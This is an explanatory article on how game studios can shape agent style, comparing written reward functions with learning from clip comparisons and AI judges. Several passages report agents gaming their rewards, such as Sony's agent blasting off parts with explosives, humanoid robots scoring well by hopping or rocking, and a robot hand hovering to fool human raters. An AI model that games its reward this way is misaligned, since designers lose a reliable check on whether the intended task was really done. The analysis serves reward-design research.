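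The technique starts with a potential, Φ(*s*), which is a number for every situation *s*. In the prototype, this number comes from the style network. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, it earns the extra reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 1 beside a wall and 5 in open space, and γ is 1. Moving into the open earns 4, waiting there earns nothing, and going back to the wall loses 4. The agent can no longer collect an endless reward by standing in the open.

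Over a whole run, most of the extra reward cancels. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), which removes the γΦ(*s*₁) from the step before. After *n* steps, the total is

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If runs end, the potential must be zero in every final situation, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. The total added reward is then −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same addition, so the best policy for the task is still the best. This guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, so the style network can keep learning.

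### How can a style survive this?

By the same guarantee, shaping should not stop the agent from hugging the walls. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per second and takes 10 seconds to reach the circle along the walls, or 12 seconds by the central path. It scores −10 along the walls and −12 by the central path. Shaping adds the same amount to both scores, so the path along the walls still scores higher.

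Aytemiz and colleagues wrote that shaping "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" but makes that behaviour much easier to reach. But Microsoft Research reports that training with shaping was better at both keeping the task reward high and producing the style.

The central path may be just as fast as the other, in which case both are best and the agent can settle on either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potential. Shaping therefore gives the agent an initial preference, which experience later corrects wherever it leads to worse results. An agent that starts out favouring open space has no reason to give up a central path that is just as fast.

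Training may also stop before the agent has found the best policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns, and a partly trained agent may show a style that more training would remove. A designer could be satisfied with the agent at that point and save it, but the agent might return to the walls if an engineer later trained it for longer.

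Finally, the program may not apply the formula exactly. Microsoft Research describes subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current one, without mentioning γ. If the agent discounts future rewards but the formula omits γ, the extra rewards no longer cancel completely. Apart from gains or losses at the start and end of a run, a fraction 1 − γ of the ordinary style reward remains, which is 1 percent when γ is 0.99. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also examines whether the guarantee still holds with common features of modern training, such as stored play and rescaled rewards. Neither Microsoft publication includes a test that would show which explanation is right.

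### Setting a limit on what style may cost

A designer who wants a character to keep away from walls will probably accept a slightly slower character. The prototype's automatic scheduler lets the designer decide how much slower. If the agent loses 1 point per second, a task reward of −15 means it took 15 seconds, so the designer can think in terms of a 15-second limit, which is easier than choosing to weight style four times as heavily as the task.

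The scheduler raises the weight on style while the agent performs well and lowers it when performance drops. If *J* is the current task reward, *J*₀ the task reward at the start and *J*min the lowest the designer will accept, the weight is

*A* = *A*max × (*J* − *J*min) / (*J*₀ − *J*min)

Suppose the agent starts at 150 and the designer accepts 110. The weight is highest at 150, half as large at 130, and zero at 110.

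The researchers tried five limits between 150 and 110. In each case, the agent's task reward fell to about the limit and stayed there. The lower the limit, the farther the agent kept from the walls. With the limit at 150, the agent could not give up any task reward and did not move away from the walls.

These agents gave up task reward to gain style. Exact potential-based shaping would create no lasting incentive to make that trade, but the article does not state whether these runs used shaping. If they did, it did not keep the agents at the best policy for the task. Otherwise, the scheduler alone kept style from dominating the agents' behavior.

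Aytemiz and colleagues suggest using the scheduler for a racing game, where a designer could ask for the most reckless driving that still finishes the level in 30 seconds. The agent could still exploit mistakes in the style network within that limit. If a reckless drive takes 25 seconds, the agent could spend the other five repeating a manoeuvre the network overrates.

### Three launch pads in *Bleeding Edge*

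In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the commercial game *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four fight each other. Players start at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three launch pads, which throw them onto different parts of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad. An ideal agent reaches it in about ten seconds, while an agent that acts at random never reaches any pad.

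The agent saw only the screen image, ten times a second, and acted through a gamepad's buttons and joysticks. Jelley and colleagues borrowed their procedure from language model training, in which a model first learns to imitate a large body of text and later learns from preferences.

| Stage | Learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of players | 9,875 hours of recorded play | 56% of runs reach a pad |
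| Imitation of selected runs | 300 recordings | 89% of runs reach a pad |
| Training a reward network | About 100 synthetic comparisons | Over 90% of test pairs predicted correctly |
| Reinforcement learning | 9,600 new runs | Left pad reached consistently, right pad in about 40% of runs |
| Extra imitation, added before reinforcement learning | The 200 runs with the highest predicted reward | Nearly 100% for either pad |

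After imitating players, the agent favoured the middle pad, as they did. It often failed, probably because the recordings covered thirteen characters and longer stretches of play, while the tests always used one character and began at the starting point. The 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, showed only the character used in the tests on its way to a pad.

The broader recordings were still useful. An agent that learned from the 300 recordings alone failed in about 20 percent of runs, while one that learned from both sets failed in about 10 percent. When the first agent missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad, whereas the second could often turn round and try again.

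A program then compared the agent's whole runs, which lasted up to ten seconds, instead of clips of one or two seconds. A run that reached the chosen pad ranked above one that reached another pad, and a run that reached any pad ranked above one that reached none. If two runs tied, the shorter one ranked higher.

Jelley and colleagues estimate that 100 such comparisons would take a person less than an hour. The count of 100 overstates how much information the network received, because the program compared every run in a sample with every other. Fifteen runs make 105 pairs, but ranking all fifteen conveys at most about 40 bits.

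The reward network could learn from so little because it reused the agent's way of processing the screen. A network that received random combinations of the image's pixels did worse. For the right-hand pad, its accuracy fell to about 20 percent with more comparisons. The researchers suspect it had learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84 percent of the successful right-hand runs began. This resembles the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues found in simulated robots.

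### Why the right-hand pad was harder

The two outer pads seem equally hard to reach, and the better reward network predicted choices about equally well for both. The problem was the agent's existing habits. Its runs to the left-hand pad came fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1 percent of its runs to the right-hand pad came from the two starting points on the right.

About 30 percent of the agent's runs ended at each pad, so only about 3 in 1,000 went from the right-hand side to the right-hand pad. At that rate, the 9,600 training runs, which took about a day, would include about 29 such runs. Half of the runs therefore gave the agent almost no chance to learn which behavior the reward network scored highly. An agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would reach the pad 50 percent of the time, close to the 40 percent observed.

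As in Montezuma's Revenge, a learned reward was of little use until the agent produced the behaviour that earned it. The 300 selected recordings had raised the success rate but made the agent's runs less varied. When the researchers went back to the earlier agent, which had only imitated players in general, it learned the two pads more evenly, but it learned more slowly and reached a lower final success rate.

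The extra stage solved the problem without more reinforcement learning. The reward network scored the 1,000 runs already collected, and the agent imitated the top fifth. This made runs to the chosen pad more common from the start, so the agent earned the reward often enough to learn from it. The final agents were nearly perfect, but their reward networks were trained on about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, so the results do not show what an hour of a designer's choices would achieve.

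Choosing a launch pad is also closer to a goal than to a style. A short rule can express it, and the program that made the labels used one. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can steer an agent that plays a commercial game from the screen, but much weaker evidence that they can teach qualities such as stealth. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback from a game designer will generally be necessary, and that it may contain mistakes.

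### Always preferring the player's clip

A studio could also skip the comparisons and always treat recorded play as the better clip. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent and two universities, introduces a method of this kind called ALIGN-GAP. It starts with an agent that already plays well and a few recordings of the kind of player the agent should resemble, such as a cautious beginner or someone trying to finish quickly.

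The program pairs a clip from the recordings with a clip of the agent's play and labels the first as better. A reward network learns from these labels using the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Ibarz and colleagues had made their extra labels for Atari in much the same way.

Agents that trained directly on this reward often forgot how to play. On one task with a simulated runner, the recorded play scored 105 in the original game and the agent ended up with about zero. Liu and colleagues therefore made two changes. One was to calibrate the reward:

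*R*cal = *R*(τ) − *R*(τ′)

Here τ is an extract from the agent's current play, and τ′ is the same extract with the actions the original agent would have taken in those situations. If the network scores the current actions 6 and the original ones 5, the agent's reward is 1. The reward starts at zero because the two sets of actions are the same. It increases only if the agent becomes more like the recorded player, and the agent gets no credit for habits it already shared with that player.

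The other change was to introduce the new reward gradually:

reward = (1 − α) × game reward + α × *R*cal

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 during training. With both changes, the runner's score came within 1 point of the recorded play. Because the game reward has no weight by the end of training, ALIGN-GAP doesn't let a designer set a minimum performance, as Microsoft's scheduler does.

Liu and colleagues tested 21 combinations of task and style, using ten recorded runs for each. In 17 of them, ALIGN-GAP came closer than any rival method to the score of the recorded play. The researchers acknowledge that similar scores are weak evidence of similar style, because a cautious player and a careless one can earn the same score.

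Better evidence comes from the 12 tasks with simulated robots, where the researchers knew the reward function behind each style. ALIGN-GAP came closer to the recorded play than every rival in 11 of them, judged by that function. In Space Invaders, the researchers compared pictures of the invaders left at the end of a game. The agents appeared to have picked up habits such as attacking the second and fourth columns.

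The recordings came from programs, although the paper calls them human data. For the robots, Liu and colleagues trained other agents on altered rewards, such as one that counted forward movement ten times as heavily, and recorded those agents. For the Atari games, they used a Google dataset of DQN agents recorded during training, and had a program sort the runs into styles. The results therefore show that ALIGN-GAP can copy another program's style from ten runs, but human play is likely to be less regular.

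A designer can set an agent's style by choosing whose play it copies, which would suit someone who wants an opponent that could pass for a person. But the automatic labels favour everything that distinguishes the player from the agent, including clumsy steering and missed jumps. Similar automatic labels lowered an agent's score in Breakout. A designer who compares clips can reward a player's boldness and penalise the mistakes.

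A game in development also has few players for an agent to copy. The designer could play and record ten runs, but that is teaching by demonstration, with its usual limits.

### What working designers have tried

In all three projects, researchers or programs stood in for the designer. Microsoft Research wrote in February 2021 that its findings still needed a user study. Its open questions included whether designers would watch the training continuously or give feedback in batches, and what they would need to see to choose well. No study published since then appears to have had working designers train a character by choosing between clips. *Navigates Like Me* (2023), which examines how people judge human-like movement in games, still lists learning from the preferences of players and designers as future work.

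The closest evidence from designers is about demonstrations rather than clips. In 2022, Sestini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional level and game designers about EA's imitation method for testing levels. The designers watched a video of the method but did not use it. Thirteen agreed that automatic testing inside the game editor would be useful. One objected that "demonstrations take time, which would push busy level designers to not use it". Choosing between clips might partly answer that objection, though watching clips takes time too.

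The designers also rated nine features of a testing agent from 1 to 7. The ability to explore beyond the demonstrations had the highest average rating, 6.8, and control over the agent's behaviour had the lowest, 4.2. In the interview study, however, control was a central difficulty. The results probably differ because the survey was about testing, where unexpected behaviour can reveal a fault in the level, whereas in a finished game it can spoil a scene.

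People have judged trained characters after training ended. For *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), an experienced player faced either EA's new goalkeeper or the old one in 400 short games, without knowing which. The player found the new goalkeeper's movement much more realistic. This is a useful final check, but it is one person's opinion, and the goalkeeper did not learn from it.

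In June 2026, Sestini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work on a tool that would let designers shape the qualitative behaviour of characters in production. They added that nobody had explored whether demonstrations, comparisons or reward shaping would work best for designers.

Their work on the goalkeeper also shows how quickly such a tool might need to work. They wanted a full training run to finish overnight and a correction to take about four hours. In the *Bleeding Edge* experiment, reinforcement learning alone took about a day for each pad, partly because the game had to run in real time.

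Two newer systems give people control in other ways. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes agents whose style a user can choose while they are running. In *Demonstration of MANA* (Tahmasbi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), developers take control of several characters during play and demonstrate what each should do.

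## How does judging clips compare with writing the reward?

Judging clips is worth a game studio's time only if it can do something that a well-written reward function can't. The strongest recent case for writing the reward is Sony's *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (July 2026), which describes agents trained on written rewards for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* and the action game *Horizon Forbidden West*. A user can change an agent's style while it is playing.

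### One agent, twenty styles

In *Horizon Forbidden West*, the heroine fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. Sony's researchers wanted one agent that could win these fights in whatever way a user asked for. Its reward at each step is

*r* = *r*_task + θ₁*r*₁ + θ₂*r*₂ + … + θ_N*r*_N

The task reward, *r*_task, stays the same throughout. Each of the other rewards measures one style, such as fighting with the spear, and its weight θ sets how much that style counts.

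Suppose an arrow earns 3 points of task reward and a spear blow earns 2, and the spear style adds 1 point per blow, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, a spear blow earns 2.5 points, so the agent does better with arrows. With a weight of 2, it earns 4 points, so the agent does better with the spear.

Normally, each set of weights would need its own agent. Sony's agent receives the weights as part of its observation, so a single policy can learn what to do under any of them. The training program draws new weights at the start of each fight and usually gives only one style a nonzero weight. It also reuses each recorded step with four other random sets of weights, calculating the reward for that step under each set. Without this reuse, the agent won fewer fights and followed the requested styles less closely.

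The researchers trained five agents and tested them in 57,000 fights covering 20 styles and 19 kinds of machine. For most styles, the style score is the share of total damage that the agent inflicted in the requested way. For styles that involve removing parts of a machine, it is the share of those parts that the agent removed. The table shows some of the results.

| Requested style | Style score | Fights won |
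|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Skykiller (a spike thrower) | 1.00 | 99% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 88% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
| Spear | 0.90 | 83% |
| Fire | 0.84 | 98% |
| Shock | 0.41 | 99% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 96% |

The agent followed requests for a weapon almost perfectly. It did worse with shock, perhaps because damage counts only while the machine is stunned, so the agent must stun it first. An agent trained only for shock raised the style score to 0.56 but won just 71 percent of its fights, so learning many styles together does not fully explain the weakness.

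A user can choose how much performance to give up for style. In a separate test across the range of weights, the win rate with the spear fell from nearly 100 percent to 40 percent as the agent used it more. In *Gran Turismo 7*, saving tyres or fuel delayed the next pit stop by up to 60 percent but made each lap two to three seconds slower. After a user requested a different weapon in *Horizon Forbidden West*, the agent switched in less than a second on average.

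### What the engineers had to write

The task reward for *Horizon Forbidden West* has seven parts. The agent gains 0.03 points per unit of damage, loses 500 if the heroine dies or leaves the combat area, and loses smaller amounts for opening menus, letting the enemy go off screen and moving the camera jerkily. The trap style needed three more parts, for damage done by traps, standing too close to them and luring machines into them.

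Each style also needed a suitable range of weights. The maximum weight was 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster but 0.3 for the Skykiller, presumably because the agent already tended to use the Skykiller.

All of this relied on data from inside the game engine, which gave the agent positions, health and the state of each machine's parts as numbers. The game ran without drawing any pictures. Training took about three days on one high-end graphics processor, while around 100 other processes played the game to collect experience.

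Even this team's rewards had flaws. The rewards for the part-removal styles counted a part as removed whether it came off intact or was destroyed, so the agent learned the crude tactic of blasting off several parts at once with explosives. The agent also ran out of time in 57 of 1,140 fights against the weakest machine, the Burrower. The researchers think this happened because removing a part earned much more than destroying a weak machine, so the agent chased the Burrower looking for the perfect shot. Under the published weights, removing a part could earn up to 1,500 points, while dealing all the damage a Burrower can take earned about 3.

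The results show that written rewards can control style very well when the game already measures it. However, the style scores use nearly the same measurements as the rewards, and the paper reports no judgements by players. "Uses the spear" is also much easier to measure than "stealthy".

### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how individuals write reward functions. They recruited 30 people, mostly doctoral students, from four American universities. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and each had an hour to train an agent for a very small game.

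The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step there is a 10 percent chance that it becomes thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer was 1 point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it.

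Of the 30 participants, 29 added other rewards, such as points for not being thirsty. The best policy under a participant's reward was usually correct when food and water were close together, but it was wrong for 53 percent of participants when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

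Under these rewards, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away. If the agent walks there, eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back, it earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points over 28 steps. If it spends those 28 steps at the water, drinking to avoid thirst, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

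This kind of mistake was common. In 83 percent of the sessions, participants chose rewards by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward that 22 participants had tried. For 15 participants, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. This matters because people usually design rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight research projects whose authors described their process.

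The study is strong evidence that people trained in reinforcement learning still make basic mistakes when writing rewards. But it used one toy game and short sessions, and no group judged clips, so it can't show that comparisons would have produced better agents. Annotators can make a similar mistake. If they favour clips in which the agent isn't thirsty, a reward network may learn to reward waiting at the water, just as it can learn to reward standing in a doorway on the way to a treasure.

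### The two methods side by side

| | Writing the reward | Judging clips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Someone who can program and knows how rewards add up | Someone who recognises the behaviour |
| Access to the game | Measurements of everything the reward mentions | Video that shows what matters |
| Sizes of rewards | Exact, but easy to get wrong | Estimated from many choices |
| Correcting an error | Edit the formula | Collect more comparisons |
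| Changing your mind | Immediate for trained styles; otherwise new code and training | New comparisons and training |
| Typical failure | The formula leaves out something the designer wanted | The viewer misses something, or the network learns the wrong lesson |

The contractors who judged clips in the 2017 Atari experiments needed only brief instructions, though an engineer still has to set up the training. The expertise needed to write a reward depends on the task. EA's researchers thought a professional goalkeeper could define a reward for goalkeeping.

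A written reward for removing a machine's canister works only if the program can detect when a canister has come off. Comparisons don't need this, because the annotator can see it happen and the reward network can learn from pictures. But the game has to draw those pictures. Sony trained its agent on a version of the game without graphics and recorded videos on the normal version, which behaved slightly differently. Annotators judging clips from the normal version would therefore see play slightly different from the agent's play in training.

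An engineer can subtract exactly 500 points for dying. An annotator comparing clips can't specify such a number, which is partly why agents trained on comparisons did badly in Seaquest. But an exact number helps only if it is right, and the right number can depend on the learning algorithm. In one of Booth and colleagues' simulations, an agent trained with a set of four rewards stayed fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but for about 13,000 with the same rewards when it was 0.99.

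**Correcting an error.** Sony's researchers could trace the use of explosives to a rule that did not distinguish detached parts from destroyed ones, and an engineer could change that rule. A reward network has no such rule to edit, and Tien and colleagues had to investigate theirs to learn why it made a simulated arm spin. But a readable reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot the mistake. Booth and colleagues' participants had only four numbers to check, and about half of the participants still submitted a faulty set.

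Sony's agent is the easiest to redirect when the goal changes, as long as the new request is among the styles it has learned. In *Gran Turismo 7*, reversing the sign of the weight on tyre wear even produced a new style, drifting round corners. A style that no existing reward measures needs new code and more training. With comparisons, an already competent agent can learn a new style from few answers, such as the 50 in Microsoft's prototype, but someone has to remove the answers about the old goal or outweigh them with new ones.

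The boat in CoastRunners, trained on the game's score, circled because the score left out finishing the race, while the robot hand trained on clip comparisons hovered because people mistook hovering for a grasp. When a game's score is the actual goal, it is usually the better reward, as it was in most of the Atari games in the 2018 experiments.

### AI models as annotators

An AI model can do the annotator's job, as in the VLM-AR3L method described above. To choose the model, Chen and colleagues tested ten candidates, using 100 pairs of images for each of ten tasks. Two of the candidates specialise in matching images to text, and one of those two was tested only on Minecraft.

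The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose correctly in 70 to 91 percent of pairs, depending on the task. Several other models scored close to 50 percent on most tasks, which is no better than guessing. Phi-3.5, a small model, scored 90 percent on milking a cow and shearing a sheep but 52 percent on a simulated football task. A studio therefore needs to test a model on its own game.

The researchers used single images because models judged them more reliably than several images or a video. However, fast movements and changes of pace are hard to judge from a single image. The researchers also found that training a network on the model's answers worked better than asking the model to judge every step, because the network averaged out some of the model's mistakes.

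The difficulty remained with a newer model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, GPT-5.6 Luna either compared pairs of images or ranked three to five images at once, and agents learned three simulated robot-arm tasks from its answers. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

| Task | Pairs | Best result with rankings | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 89% | 89% | 86% |
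| Close a door | 39% | 54% | 100% |
| Press a button | 38% | 45% | 88% |

The column for rankings shows the best of six versions, and results varied too much between runs to show that rankings work better than pairs. But the gap between AI judgements and the true reward is large for the door and the button. The tasks were also favourable, because the researchers had tried various camera positions, made the robot transparent so it would not block the view, and avoided complex scenes, especially ones that involved grasping. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful agents in a preliminary test.

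Replacing people may save less time than it seems. The model answered 728 questions about pairs in each training run. An annotator would need about an hour to do the same at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed for people, one answer every five seconds. The saving matters much more when an agent needs hundreds of thousands of answers.

### Whose intention does an AI judge express?

An AI judge works from the designer's description and has to fill in whatever it leaves out. For "open the drawer", that may not matter much. For "move stealthily", the judge has to decide how slow is too slow, or whether crossing a lit room is acceptable if nobody is looking. The agent then learns the judge's idea of stealth. A designer who judges the clips can apply a preference without first putting it into words.

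Different models also judge play differently, but the five language models tested in *PREFER* broadly agreed about which games were better. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had them rate written records of whole sessions of card games. When four of the models had placed two games in different groups, the fifth rated the game from the better group higher 78 to 96 percent of the time. This does not show that people would agree with the models.

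The models sometimes disagreed sharply about the same session. After a 13–0 win in the card game Authors, one model gave the session 7 because progress was smooth, and another gave it 2 because there was little challenge or uncertainty. Neither score is obviously wrong, but an agent trained on the first model's scores would learn to win easily, while one trained on the second's might learn to keep games close.

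Some of the disagreement came from models that tend to give high or low ratings. Among pairs of models that rated the details of a session similarly, 31.5 percent of overall ratings differed by at least 2 points. Adjusting for each model's average rating reduced this to 8.8 percent. This is a reason to ask an AI judge to compare two sessions instead of rating each one, since its tendency to rate high or low then makes no difference.

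Chai and colleagues also asked the models to judge as types of player, such as a "Thrill Seeker", and used the ratings to revise the games' rules. The average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.33, but the same simulated players supplied the ratings, so the increase is weak evidence that real thrill seekers would prefer the new games. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly acknowledge in *Recursive Game Creator* that their simulated players may not represent human players, and that how long a simulated player keeps playing does not show that people would enjoy the game.

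### AI models that write the reward

A language model can also write the reward function from a description of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains how most methods of this kind work:

1. The model writes several reward functions as computer code.
2. A separate agent trains on each one.
3. The program scores the agents and keeps the best reward function.
4. The model revises that function, and the process repeats.

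In one round of a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions. The agent trained on the best one succeeded in 89 percent of attempts, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. So language models, like people, write rewards by trial and error, but they can test many more versions than a person would. Their rewards often produce much better agents than human-written rewards do.

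The search can require a lot of computation. A full search in the study's experiments trained 40 agents. If each took three days, as Sony's agent for *Horizon Forbidden West* did, a search would need 120 days of training on one graphics processor.

The search also needs a way to decide which agent is best, and comparisons can provide one. In Ma and colleagues' method for *Gran Turismo*, an AI model compares the agents, and a person then gives feedback on the winner. The person judges the behaviour, while the reward remains code that an engineer can read. This could suit a studio better than either method alone, provided that the AI judge doesn't reject the agent the designer would have preferred.

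*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether high scores in this search meant good behaviour. Two of its authors watched clips of the trained robots and rated whether they had completed the task. The correlation between these ratings and the benchmark's own scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 for robots assisting a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

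Some of this gap came from the benchmarks' human-written rewards. Nine of 67 humanoid robots scored more than 75 percent of the maximum, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A search guided by such a score can produce a cleverly written reward that encourages the wrong behaviour.

The rest of the gap came partly from what people could not see. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A person or an AI model watching the video would have trouble judging that force. A written penalty for force works better here because the simulator can measure the force directly.

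The two raters agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. Still, they suggest that a studio teaching a style should be careful about mixing answers from several annotators, since the network may learn a compromise that none of them wanted.

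### When to use each method

Writing the reward is the better choice when the game already measures what the designer cares about, when exact reward sizes matter, or when someone must be able to inspect the result. It also suits games in which players or designers want to switch between many known styles, as in Sony's work. Designers should test the reward in more than one version of the task and with more than one learning algorithm, since Booth and colleagues found mistakes that appeared only when one of these changed.

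Judging clips makes more sense than writing a reward when the designer can recognise the behaviour but can't measure it, and when a short clip is enough to tell good behaviour from bad. The agent must already show the wanted behaviour at least sometimes, or the annotator will have nothing to choose. Someone also has to keep judging new clips as the agent changes. An AI model can take over much of this work if the goal can be described briefly and seen in an image, but the designer should first compare a sample of the model's judgments with their own.

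For a character in a commercial game, a mixture of written and learned rewards will often be best. Microsoft's prototype, for example, used a written reward for the task and a learned one for style. Sony's formula could also combine the two, because its style rewards can be any numbers that a program can calculate. A network trained on a designer's comparisons could supply the reward for "stealthy" while engineers wrote the one for using traps. Sony did not test this, and a user who increased the weight on a learned style would also increase the effect of the network's mistakes.

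Comparisons can also check a written reward before anyone trains an agent on it for days. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure to help practitioners choose a reward function that fits someone else's preferences. The measure is based on whether the reward function and the person rank the same runs in the same order. In the food-and-water game, the designer would prefer the run in which the agent eats ten times to the one in which it stays at the water. The participant's reward function gave the first run 3.7 points and the second 8.4, so a single comparison would have exposed the mistake. Changing the reward of 0.3 to zero would put these two runs in the right order, with 1 point for the first and none for the second, and further comparisons could test the other three numbers.
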